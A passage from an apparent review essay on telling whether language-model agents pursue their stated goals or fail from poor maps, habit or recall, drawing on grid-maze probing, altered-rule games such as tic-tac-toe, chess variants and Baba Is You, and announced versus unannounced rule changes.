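A person with a bad map can take a wrong turning while still trying to reach the right town. Arghal and colleagues tried to recover the agent's map to find out whether its mistakes were of this kind.

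A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. The researchers recorded the activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from these activations what was at a given pair of coordinates. Applying the probe to every square produces a complete map.

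The probe's maps were imprecise, with around 70% of squares identified correctly. Accuracy was highest on 11 × 11 grids, at 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. The probe usually marked the goal's true square as the goal, but often marked neighbouring squares too. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. It identified walls less reliably.

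The researchers took the most probable squares for the agent and the goal, ran the path planner on the decoded map, and compared its moves with the agent's. The last column of the table gives the share of the agent's wrong moves that would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate.

| Grids | Moves optimal in the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
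|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| No inner walls | 100.0% | 94.6% | no wrong moves |
| Wall density 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Wall density 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| Wall density 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Wall density 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
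| Wall density 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The last column averages about 58% across the five sizes. Arghal and colleagues infer that a substantial fraction of the failures are due to inaccurate or fuzzy representations of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The inference holds only if the agent used the decoded map, and there is reason to doubt that it did. If the agent had been following that map, its moves should have fitted it better than they fitted the true grid, but at every grid size they fitted it worse. The figures in the table imply that about 13% of all moves were right only in the true grid and about 8% only on the decoded map. Many of the map's errors must therefore come from the probe. This is not surprising, since the probe sees three tokens, whereas the model can refer back to the whole text of the grid while it reasons.

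Some wrong moves will also be optimal on a wrong map by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four directions are usually optimal wherever the goal is. The 58% would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for maps with random errors of the same size. When Arghal and colleagues allowed three, five or ten candidate squares for the agent and the goal, the agent's moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the true grid. But each extra candidate gives more moves a chance to count as optimal.

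They also used activation patching to test directly whether the activations they had read affected the agent's choice. They took pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which the agent or the goal stood in different places, so that no move was optimal in both. They then copied activations from one run into the other and checked whether the model switched moves. When they copied one layer at a time, the model never switched in 456 runs, whether they copied activations at the tokens where the probe had read the map or even at the tokens of the grid itself.

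Copying all the layers at once, either at the grid tokens or just before the answer, did change the move. This is limited evidence, because replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's text is nearly the same as giving it the other grid. The information may be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest. So far, an observer can decode a map from the model, but there is little evidence that the model uses it to choose moves.

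A newer experiment on the same model suggests a different kind of mistake. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B in a 5 × 5 grid where it could see only the four adjacent squares, while the software kept a list of everything the model had seen. The model reached the goal in 54.57% of attempts, and in 32.5% it moved back and forth between the same squares at least once. Yet a linear probe correctly recovered the state of all 25 squares 72% of the time.

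Luo and colleagues trained another probe to rank the four possible moves. In 37.5% of the decisions, the probe picked the best move and the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in 0.1%. Because the probe was trained on correct answers, its success shows that the model's activations contained enough information to choose well, but not that the model had worked out the best move itself. Still, a faulty map is a poor explanation for the model's errors when that information was present.

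An agent can miss the square it was told to reach because it has a bad map or because it uses a good map poorly. Neither kind of mistake suggests a different goal unless the errors consistently lead somewhere else, as the moves towards the key may have done.

### When part of the map is hidden

An agent that can't see the whole maze has to explore, remember and revise its route, and it can fall into routines. Arghal and colleagues also tested this condition by covering the grid in fog that lifted within three squares of the agent and supplying the history of its moves. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. The researchers set the condition aside because they couldn't distinguish a weak explorer from an agent that wasn't pursuing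 the goal.

Other experiments show that the difficulty is not universal. Sandfuchs and colleagues used three 19 × 21 mazes, ranked easy, medium and hard, in which the agent knew where the goal was but saw only a 5 × 5 window around itself. The software kept the revealed squares on the map. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B reached the goal in every attempt. In the medium maze, without worked examples in the prompt, they averaged 48 and 52 steps, while the shortest route took 25. That is a harsh standard, because even a faultless explorer would enter some dead ends without seeing the hidden walls. GPT-5-mini always succeeded in the easy and hard mazes but never in the medium one, so judging an agent by a single layout can mislead.

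In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents find several hidden squares and visit them in the right order. The squares had meaningless codes for names, so the agents could not recall anything useful from the names. The researchers counted moves that no reasonable strategy would produce, such as circling through explored ground. The best of 13 models always succeeded. Exploration errors accounted for about 95% of the variation in the models' success rates, while errors in using what they had already found accounted for less than 1%.

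When the software gave the agents organised notes on the map and the tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 51.9% to 88.9%. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from losing track of this information. An experimenter who saw only the lower success rates might have concluded that the agents pursued the goal half-heartedly.

Agents that succeed equally often can also behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of the task Claude tended to go straight to squares it knew about, while Gemini kept looking into unexplored ones on the way. Some newer models still waste moves. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), where agents uncover a hidden image piece by piece, GPT-5.6-Terra had a revisit rate of 46.1% on the harder level, even with a map, while Claude-5-Fable searched thoroughly and seldom went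 back.

Hidden layouts also let the experimenter move something after the agent has learned its location. In *Theory of Space* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues let models explore a set of rooms, moved or turned some of the objects, and then let the models look again. The models often kept reporting the old positions, even after observing the new ones. The problem was much worse when they saw images than when they read descriptions. An agent with this weakness might walk to the goal's old location, as an agent acting from habit would, while still trying to reach the goal.

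One way to tell these apart is to ask the model about the map separately. *When Memory Lies* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenter stores a written memory of an 8 × 8 grid and then changes the grid. The model first checks each memory entry against what it can now see, and then has to cross the grid. If it identifies the outdated entries but follows them anyway, it has noticed the change and failed to act on it.

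### A long run-in

Animal psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. In the 1940s Edward Tolman found that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts this result as an early argument for mental maps. The shortcut was informative because the rats had a practised route to give up, which GPT-OSS-20B did not have.

A language-model agent could learn a habitual route through further training. *Align While Search* (2025) describes agents trained on examples of searching for objects in a household. In new homes with a similar layout but different object locations, they repeated the order of rooms from their training in 84.5% of searches. This resembles the CoinRun result, except that these agents did not know where the object was, so it was sensible to try the usual rooms first. The repetition would be suspicious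 only if they could have seen that the object was elsewhere.

A routine can also form in the model's input, without any training. *MOON* (2026) examines agents that follow written instructions through buildings. When agents had taken a wrong turn and just stepped forward, they carried on without turning in 48.1% of cases, whereas a shortest-path planner would have done so in 1.9%. When the researchers cleared the record of what the agents had seen earlier, the agents' figure fell to 10.9%. The agents' locations and instructions were unchanged, so the record itself was causing many of them to keep going the wrong way.

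Both results suggest how to make the rotated grids informative. An experimenter could have the agent solve one partly hidden maze 30 times, with the earlier attempts in its input, and then rotate the maze so that the old sequence of moves runs into walls. It might be even better to open a shortcut through a wall beside the usual route, because blocking the old route forces every agent to do something different. With the old route still open, an agent following its instructions to take the fewest steps should use the shortcut, while an agent repeating its earlier moves should walk past it.

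Setting off along the old route is not a sign of habit if the agent cannot yet see that the layout has changed, so the test must let the agent see the change. In the simulations of *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026), three kinds of agent did equally well in an unchanged maze. When a gate on the usual route closed, the agent that never updated its map kept heading for the gate and failed. The agent that learned only from what it could see also started along the usual route, but turned back once the closed gate came into view. The fully informed agent changed course almost at once.

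The experiment would also need a second agent with the same map, view and instructions, but no record of the 30 earlier attempts. If the second agent goes through the gap and the first walks past it, the record explains the difference. If both walk past the gap, they may not have noticed it.

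## Do altered rules separate recall of a familiar game from play towards its goal?

Before an experiment starts, a language model has already been trained on text containing a great many games of chess and tic-tac-toe, along with advice on which moves win. An experimenter can create a counterfactual variant of a known game by keeping its pieces and look but changing a rule or the winning condition. A player who recalls the old game will keep making the old moves, even when a player trying to win under the new rule would have to make different ones.

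In most of these tests the instructions state the new rule. An agent that had to discover the rule would face an extra difficulty.

### When completing a line loses

In one variant of tic-tac-toe, the player who completes a line of three loses. Suppose X is to move here:

```
X | X | _
O | O | _
_ | X | O
```

In the ordinary game, X wins by taking the top-right square to complete the top row. Under the new rule, that move loses immediately, but X has two other choices.

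If X takes the middle-right square, O replies at the bottom left without completing a line. Only the top-right square remains, so X has to fill it, which completes the top row and loses the game.

If X takes the bottom-left square instead, O has to choose between top right and middle right. Middle right would complete a row for O, so O takes top right. X then fills the last square, and the game is a draw because nobody has a line. The bottom-left square is therefore X's only good move.

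In the ordinary game, a player who couldn't win immediately would take the middle-right square to block O. Blocking is a mistake in the variant because O would lose by completing the row.

Four simple ways of choosing a move give four different patterns:

| How X chooses | Top right | Middle right | Bottom left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the winning move of the ordinary game | always | never | never |
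| Guesses | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Avoids completing a line, but looks no further ahead | never | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Looks ahead for the best result under the new rule | never | never | always |

To avoid the top-right square, X only has to apply the new rule to the next move, but to avoid the middle-right square, X has to think through O's reply and the move after that. A player who understood the rule but calculated badly should therefore make most of its errors at middle right. If most errors are at top right instead, recall is the better explanation. Errors at middle right are harder to interpret because they could come from poor calculation or from the old habit of blocking.

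One position is too little to go on, so an experimenter would collect many and look at where the errors fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 positions has four losing moves, one of which would have won the ordinary game. The agent makes 40 errors. If they were scattered evenly, about 10 would be old winning moves, a share c of 0.25. If 30 of them are old winning moves, the observed share s is 0.75, and a simple score for the excess is

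(s − c) / (1 − c) = (0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.67

A score of 0 means that the errors are scattered evenly, and 1 means that every error is the old winning move. If errors were scattered evenly, 30 or more out of 40 would be the old winning move in far fewer than one in a million experiments.

An even spread of errors is a crude baseline, though, because some bad moves look attractive for reasons unrelated to the old game. A better baseline is the same agent's errors in an equivalent game that doesn't look like tic-tac-toe. In this game, players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and whoever first holds three numbers that add up to 15 loses. If the numbers are written in a square, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom, the sets of three that add up to 15 are exactly the eight lines of tic-tac-toe. Every position on the board therefore has an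 equivalent in the number game, with the same consequences. In the equivalent of the position above, X holds 2, 7 and 3, and loses by picking 6. If an agent avoids the 6 but completes the row on the board, difficulty in looking ahead can't explain the mistake.

An agent that plays the old winning moves clearly more often than expected may be recalling them, or it may still be trying to complete a line and be good at it, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level. Tic-tac-toe is too small and too well known to distinguish these explanations. A larger board would help, such as the 4 × 4 grid in one game from *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), where three in a row loses. If the agent repeatedly built up lines over several moves on that board, against an opponent trying to prevent it, that would look more like a leftover goal than a remembered move.

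### The same board, judged twice

In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) gave 14 models that can read images a task close to this example. The models saw finished boards from tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi and Dots and Boxes, 300 for each game, and had to name the winner or the loser. Half the questions used the ordinary rule, and the other half used the same boards with the rule reversed, so that three in a row lost or the player with fewer pieces won. There were no draws, so guessing would score 50%.

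On average, the models were right 67.1% of the time under the ordinary rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones. GPT-5.2 did better than most, at 88.0% and 76.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that did better under the reversed rules, rising from 66.8% to 71.7%.

When a question has only two possible answers, reliance on the old rule is easy to spot because it pushes accuracy under the reversed one below 50%. In Reversi, a small open model called Molmo2-4B scored 65.1% under the ordinary rule and 22.2% under the reversed one, so it gave the old rule's answer to 77.8% of the reversed questions, more than guessing would explain. In Connect Four, the models averaged 52.9% under the reversed rule but only 57.3% under the ordinary one, so many may have been unable to find the line.

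Alam then replaced the words "winner" and "loser" with the invented tags KAP and POM. For example, the rule might be that the player with fewer pieces is KAP, and the question would be who is KAP. The gap almost disappeared, with accuracy at 65.4% under the ordinary rules and 63.1% under the reversed ones. When Alam added an explanation that KAP means a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one, the gap returned, with accuracy at 66.2% under the ordinary rules and 53.5% under the reversed ones.

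This is a good control for difficulty, because the boards and the logic stay the same and only the associations change. Subtracting the gap with neutral tags from the gap with familiar words gives an estimate of how much those associations cost:

(67.1 − 52.5) − (65.4 − 63.1) = 12.3 percentage points

Letting the models reason before answering made them more accurate, but didn't remove the effect. They scored 85.0% and 74.1% with the familiar words, and 84.8% and 84.1% with the neutral tags.

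However, Alam's models never had to choose a move. A model can name the right winner by applying a definition to a finished board, without trying to win. The experiment shows that the familiar meaning of winning can override a stated rule, so a test of play would need to control for that.

### Knights where the bishops should be

The best-known experiment with an altered game is in an older paper, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), in which Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the conditions of 11 tasks that language models did well, including chess. For chess, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, then asked whether a sequence of four opening moves was legal. When it reasoned step by step, GPT-4 correctly judged 87.8% of the openings in ordinary chess and 53.6% in the variant, where guessing would again give 50%. To check that the model had understood the change, they also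 asked where the knights and bishops started, and GPT-4 always answered correctly.

Wu and colleagues attribute drops like this to procedures that work only for the usual version of a task. In chess, though, GPT-4's score shows that it was not simply reciting the ordinary game. Every opening they used was legal in one of the two set-ups and illegal in the other, so a model that ignored the swap would be wrong about the variant whenever it was right about ordinary chess. Such a model would score about 12%, whereas GPT-4 scored 53.6%.

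The model may have been guessing, or it may have used the old arrangement for about 45% of the openings and the new one for the rest. With its usual accuracy, that would produce the same average. If it was switching between arrangements, it would probably be consistent on some kinds of opening, so a breakdown by opening might distinguish switching from guessing. As with Alam's finished boards, though, judging whether a move is legal doesn't require wanting to win.

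### Familiar rules on unfamiliar boards

Another way to stop a model from relying on recall is to keep the rules of chess but change the position. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) compiled three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained familiar positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The second came from playing ten random moves for each side from the normal start. For the third, they scattered the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board.

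Each model was asked for one move per position. The table shows how often that move was illegal, with each model at its lowest reasoning setting.

| Model | Familiar positions | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence that the models don't generalise well, since the rules for moving a bishop are the same wherever it stands. That seems reasonable, but the scattered positions may also be harder. For instance, the side to move can be in check, which makes most moves illegal. The study also counted answers that were not valid chess notation as illegal moves, and these made up 14.4% of Claude's answers over all three sets.

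More reasoning improved play. At a moderate reasoning setting, GPT-5 lost an average of 0.12 pawns' worth of advantage per move in familiar positions. With scattered pieces, it still lost about three pawns' worth per move, while writing about five times as much. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of move quality can't fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

An illegal move can't bring a player closer to winning, so a high rate of illegal moves is better evidence of capability failure than of a different goal. The agent may also be recalling the familiar game if its illegal moves would be normal in a standard position, but the rate alone doesn't show that.

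A player can also make legal moves without getting closer to winning. In *LLM Chess* (2025), by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, models played complete games against an opponent that moved at random, and could ask for a list of legal moves at any time. Models without special training in reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by failing to follow the instructions and won 0.7%. One version of GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, which on average ran almost to the length limit. It kept moving legally but hardly ever delivered checkmate, even under the standard rules. Giving that model a new winning condition would not help, because failing to reach the new goal would look the same as failing to reach the old one. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, won every game at its medium reasoning setting, so a test with altered rules could at least show whether its play changed.

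A network trained only on chess has much less trouble with the rules. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained such a network, with 270 million parameters, on more than 500 million positions, each labelled with the move a strong chess program chose. They then had it play Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces.

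The network moved legally 99.36% of the time in Chess960 and 95.96% of the time in Horde. On the website Lichess, where it played people and other programs, its rating was 1550 in ordinary chess, 1571 in Chess960 and 1178 in Horde, so Chess960's shuffled back row does not seem to have lowered its rating. But against five weakened versions of a chess engine, it fell from third of six in ordinary chess to fifth in Chess960, and came last in Horde. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings, so the shuffle hurts both sides, whereas the engine searches for good moves in the same way in both games.

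Horde is the more interesting test because it changes Black's objective. In the paper's results table, the network won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The text gives 76 wins as Black, which appears to be the total for both colours.) Mészáros and colleagues write that, as Black, the network "learns the strategy that capturing pieces is advantageous". But its weights were fixed, and it had no input for the new rule. Capturing undefended pieces is also good in ordinary chess, so a network with no information about the new objective would have taken pawns too.

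Most captures in Horde therefore don't distinguish recall of ordinary chess from play towards Horde's goal. A more informative position would let Black choose between taking White's last pawn, which wins Horde at once, and promoting one of its own pawns to a queen, which would usually be worth more in ordinary chess.

### Rules made of movable words

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the rules are written on the board in word tiles, and the player can change them by pushing the tiles. While the tiles spell "door is win", the player wins by reaching the door. If the player replaces "door" with "ball", the ball becomes the goal. An experimenter can therefore swap one tile, without changing the objects, and see whether the agent goes to the ball instead of the door.

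In *Baba Is AI*, Cloos, Jens and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash on a simplified version of the puzzle game Baba Is You. The models received an explanation of the rules, ten solved examples and a picture of a new puzzle, and had to write a plan such as "break this rule, make that rule, go to the door". In the easier puzzles, they only had to go to the object named in the winning rule, sometimes with another object as a distraction. Doors are exits in many games, so an agent relying on memory might prefer the door. GPT-4o made no mistakes in four of the five kinds of easy puzzle. All three models did worse on the fifth kind, which included a second winning rule about an object that wasn't in the puzzle.

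The harder puzzles required the models to combine rule changes. In one, they had to stop the walls from being solid and then make a wall the winning object. In another, Baba was trapped in a room, and the models had to break "baba is you" and make "key is you" so that the player controlled a key on the other side of the wall. Accuracy was 20.0% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 17.3% for GPT-4o and 14.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

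Some errors had little to do with the goal, such as when the models named objects that weren't in the picture or described a clear path as blocked. Cloos and colleagues also counted only exact matches with the winning plan as correct, so we can't tell from a low score whether a model was heading for the wrong object or made a mistake on the way to the right one.

van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025), in *Baba is LLM*, looked more closely at where the reasoning went wrong. They gave six models 14 levels as text and sorted the errors by stage: reading the level, stating the problem, finding a solution and listing the actions. The smaller models often failed at the first stage, and some took the word "WIN" for the object they had to reach. GPT-4o read the levels fairly well and proposed reasonable solutions, but the actions it listed often didn't match them. That pattern suggests a capability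 failure more than a different goal, since the stated solution pointed to the right place.

In two levels, GPT-4o proposed breaking rules that could not be broken. This could be recall, since breaking rules is the game's best-known trick, but it could equally be a failure to notice that the tiles were out of reach. One could test this by comparing levels that have the same tiles but make breaking a rule useful, useless or impossible.

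Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The designs are still useful, but a newer model's success would need checking, because most of the 14 levels came from a public competition and a model could have seen their solutions in training.

### Harder, or only less familiar?

A rule change can make a game harder in ways that are easy to miss. Wu and colleagues also altered SET, a card game in which each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. GPT-4 received two cards of a set and had to find the third among the cards on the table. It always succeeded under the ordinary rule, and succeeded 61% of the time under a new rule that required two of the numbers to match and the third to differ.

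Part of that drop may come from a longer search. Under the ordinary rule, the first two cards determine the third. Under the new rule, they leave two possible numbers, so the player has two cards to look for instead of one. The modified Atari games have the same problem, but experimenters usually can't retrain a language-model agent on the variant to see how learnable it is. A disguised copy of the game, like the one with numbers that add up to 15, is an easier check.

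An agent that does well in a popular variant may be recalling that variant instead of the original, because people write about variants too. Chess960, Horde and tic-tac-toe in which a line loses are all published games. Results from Wu and colleagues' arithmetic task suggest how much familiarity matters. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 74.0% of the time in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, but 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to the usual base 10, but programmers use bases 8 and 16.

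An agent can also follow the new rule without pursuing any goal beyond it. The player in the tic-tac-toe table, for example, avoids completing a line but looks no further ahead. This player would get a perfect score on a test that checks only whether moves obey the rule. To detect such players, the experimenter needs positions where several moves obey the rule but only some lead to a good result.

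An invented rule can deal with both problems. Suppose completing a row loses, while completing a column or a diagonal wins. In the tic-tac-toe position above, top right still loses at once, middle right still loses to the correct reply, and bottom left still draws. If the rule is reversed, so that rows win while columns and diagonals lose, top right wins again.

An agent that recalls the ordinary game will take the top-right square under both rules. An agent that has only learned to avoid lines will take it under neither. An agent playing for the best result should take the bottom-left square under the first rule and the top-right square under the second.

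## What difference does it make whether the change is announced?

Most of the altered games came with their new rules written out. Experimenters can't describe a rule change to an Atari agent, because its only input is the screen. With a language-model agent, they can choose whether to describe the change or let the agent find out.

If the experimenter announces the change, the agent has to understand the message and make a new plan. If not, the agent first has to notice that something went differently and work out what has changed.

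Only the replanning is direct evidence about goals. When a key stops opening a door, an agent trying to get through should look for another way in, while an agent that was just repeating a routine has no reason to. An agent can misread a message, overlook a failure or misdiagnose it, whatever its goal. If such a mistake keeps it from learning that the key is useless, the test can't show how it would have responded.

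### Four conditions

An experiment could compare an announced change with an unannounced one. It would also need two conditions without a change, one with the message and one without, because the message alone can affect the agent.

Suppose an agent has to fetch a box from behind a red door. A red, a blue and a green key are equally close. The instructions say that the blue key opens the door, and for 20 rounds it does. Before the next round, the experimenter decides separately whether to make the green key open the door instead and whether to send a message saying that it now does. The table shows which keys the agent would try.

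| How the agent chooses | Change, message | Change, no message | No change, message | No change, no message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the box | green | blue, then the others | green, then the others | blue |
| Follows the latest sentence about keys | green | blue, repeatedly | green, repeatedly | blue |
| Repeats its earlier moves | blue, repeatedly | blue, repeatedly | blue | blue |
| Recalls games in which key and door match | red, repeatedly | red, repeatedly | red, repeatedly | red, repeatedly |

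Announcing the change distinguishes goal pursuit from habit and recall, but not from instruction-following. Goal pursuit and instruction-following predict the same first key in every condition, and differ only in what they predict the agent will do after that key fails. The experimenter therefore has to let the agent continue after a failure and record its next moves. Scores alone would mislead in the third condition, because the agent that repeats its earlier moves gets the box sooner than the agent pursuing it.

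Real agents interpret instructions less literally than the agent in the second row. The prompt also tells them to fetch the box, so an agent that follows its instructions sensibly will try another key too. The test can show whether an agent follows the purpose of its instructions or only their wording, but not whether it would want the box without them.

Some software already lets experimenters vary the announcement separately from the change. *ARE* (2025) describes simulated apps in which a list determines which events trigger a notification. An agent that isn't notified of a new email can still find it by checking the inbox.

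Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, ran three of the four conditions, leaving out the one with a message but no change. Their agents worked at a computer's command line. The researchers looked at how GPT-5.5 had solved a task, found something the solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and changed it. They kept the task and the grading the same. In the announced condition, they stated in the instructions exactly what had changed but didn't suggest what to do about it.

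On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when the change was unannounced. The share of this loss that an announcement recovers is

recovered share = (P_announced − P_unannounced) / (P_unchanged − P_unannounced)

where each P is a success rate. The share averaged 71.7% and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% across the models. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed, since the same models often found another way once they knew. The missing condition could alter this estimate. A message that a folder is read-only also draws attention to the folder, and that might help or hinder the agent even if the folder were still writable.

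Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 read the records of the unannounced runs and mark how far each agent got. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% of runs and Grok in only 47.1%. Grok also identified the cause of the trouble less often, in 55.3% of runs compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.5. If each stage depends on the one before, Grok found the cause in 69% of the runs where it recognised a change, and revised its approach in 85% of the runs where it found the cause. For GPT-5.5 the figures are 97% and 99%. Most of the gap in revision therefore comes from Grok finding the cause less often, which need not mean it was less committed to the task. The comparison also favours GPT-5.5, because the researchers kept only tasks whose changed version it could solve.

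### A key that stops working

In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested an unannounced change much like the one with the keys. In each of 40 episodes in a grid world, the agent had to get through a locked door and lift a box in the far room. The blue key opened the door in episodes 1 to 20, and the green key opened it in episodes 21 to 40. A red key matched the door's color but never opened it.

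Two versions had additional rules that a player wouldn't expect. In one, the agent could lift the box only when the door was shut and the agent's hands were empty. In the other, the key only unlocked the door, and the agent then had to open it with empty hands. A third version was less adversarial.

EvoBelief is a harness, used in this experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5. It predicts what each action will do and compares the prediction with the result. After a mismatch, it forms and tests a hypothesis about what an action does under certain conditions. A hypothesis can influence the agent's plans only if it has enough independent support, and counterexamples can remove that influence. Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with a "frozen" version, in which learned rules had no influence, and with WorldEvolver, a system that stores past transitions and facts. The table gives success rates before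 and after the switch, each based on 60 episodes.

| System | Box needs a shut door | Door needs two steps | Less adversarial version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 48% → 50% |
| WorldEvolver | 0% → 0% | 7% → 17% | 20% → 27% |
| EvoBelief | 62% → 95% | 78% → 82% | 83% → 78% |

When the blue key stopped working, EvoBelief withdrew its rule about the door, experimented, and adopted a new rule. It kept getting the box by a different means, as goal pursuit predicts. Recall of familiar colours doesn't explain this, because EvoBelief still succeeded in 80.8% of episodes on new levels where the researchers had swapped all the colour and room names, while the frozen version succeeded in 7.1%.

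But the software did the detecting and revising. Without the learned rules, success stayed near zero in the two hard versions, so the result is much weaker evidence about Claude Haiku 4.5 than about the whole system.

A steady score is not a sign of adaptation. The frozen version scored 48% and 50%, but it had no learned preference for the blue key that the switch could disrupt. EvoBelief's rise from 62% to 95% is also hard to interpret, because by episode 21 it had learned about the box and the shut door, and this knowledge was still valid. Since every run included the switch, a parallel run in which the blue key kept working would show how well EvoBelief would have done without the switch.

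### When the agent expects a change

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, test agents on AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds with unfamiliar rules. They let an agent explore a world freely, then put it in a version where one rule changes partway through. They tell the agent in the prompt that a rule will change, but not which one or when, so it can't reasonably assume that the rules will stay the same.

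The agent has to name the step at which the change happened. It scores 1 for the right step or the one before, and 0 for anything earlier. If the change happened at step t* and the agent names a later step t, its score is

score = 1.377 / (1 − (t/t*) · e^(−t/t*)) − 1.178

Naming a step twice as late as the true one earns about 0.71, and even an extremely late answer earns about 0.20.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 19.8% on this task, compared with 55.8% when it had to bring part of an unchanged world into a target arrangement. An agent could come close to 19.8% without noticing the change. Random play triggered the change within 1,000 steps in 80% of cases on average, so an agent that played at random for that long and then named the last step would average about 16% or more. People scored 90.2% across all three kinds of task in the benchmark, though this figure is based on the 80th-percentile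 result among 20 attempts at each problem.

An agent that can't detect a change despite a warning will probably also miss one without a warning, and its persistence is then not evidence about its goal. An agent may also notice a contradiction without revising its beliefs. In another AutumnBench task, models had to fill in hidden parts of a recording from a world that had not changed. Warrier and colleagues found that the models often kept using the rules they had inferred earlier, even after recognising that the recording contradicted them.

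### Why an agent keeps to the old method

An agent that keeps using the blue key may be acting from habit. It may also have good reason to believe nothing has changed, or it may have missed the evidence.

In a study of causal learning, *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), the agent most likely had good reason for many of its wrong answers. The study used a blicket detector, a machine from research on children that lights up when the right objects are on it. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could place and remove five objects. It had to work out which ones mattered, and whether one of those was enough or all were necessary. At first the machine lit up only when objects A and B were both on it. After a set number of successes, the rule changed without notice. In the hardest version, the new rule required C, D and E together.

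In that version, agents gave the old answer, A and B, 33 times. The researchers report that all 33 came from episodes in which the agent answered before seeing any effect of the switch. These agents had stopped testing with a theory that had passed every test. Agents that activated the machine again after the switch never gave the old answer. When those without extra software still answered incorrectly, they named all five objects, so they had apparently dropped the old rule without finding the new one.

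Alderete and colleagues sorted the episodes by how often the machine had lit up, so the 33 cases may include agents that had seen a failure. An agent that saw A and B fail and then answered "A and B" anyway would be grouped with one that had seen no failure. In one comparison, they added a monitor, a second model that inserts a notice when a rule that used to work seems to have stopped working. With the monitor, these premature answers fell from 28% of episodes to 6%. If the agents had seen no failure, the monitor should have had nothing to detect, so either some of them had seen one or false alarms kept them experimenting for longer.

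Even after a failure, trying the old method again can be sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right key jams one time in 20, and that there is a 1% chance that the working key has changed. After one failure with the blue key, the probability of a change is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

After two failures in a row, the probability of a change is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05²), or about 0.80. One more try with the blue key is therefore reasonable, but five more are not. If keys never jammed, a single failure would prove that there had been a change. Adding noise to an experiment makes persistence harder to interpret. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, uses a grid game in which hidden "weather" changes how reliably actions work.

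An outdated belief can also come from the harness's memory. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, gave agents everyday tasks such as repaying a friend through a payment app. Each agent did the same task six times. In one arm of the experiment, the researchers silently altered the underlying database after the third time, for instance by assigning the friend's phone number to someone else. In the other arm, the database stayed the same. To isolate the effect of the change, they subtracted whatever happened in the stable arm:

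effect = (after − before, changed arm) − (after − before, stable arm)

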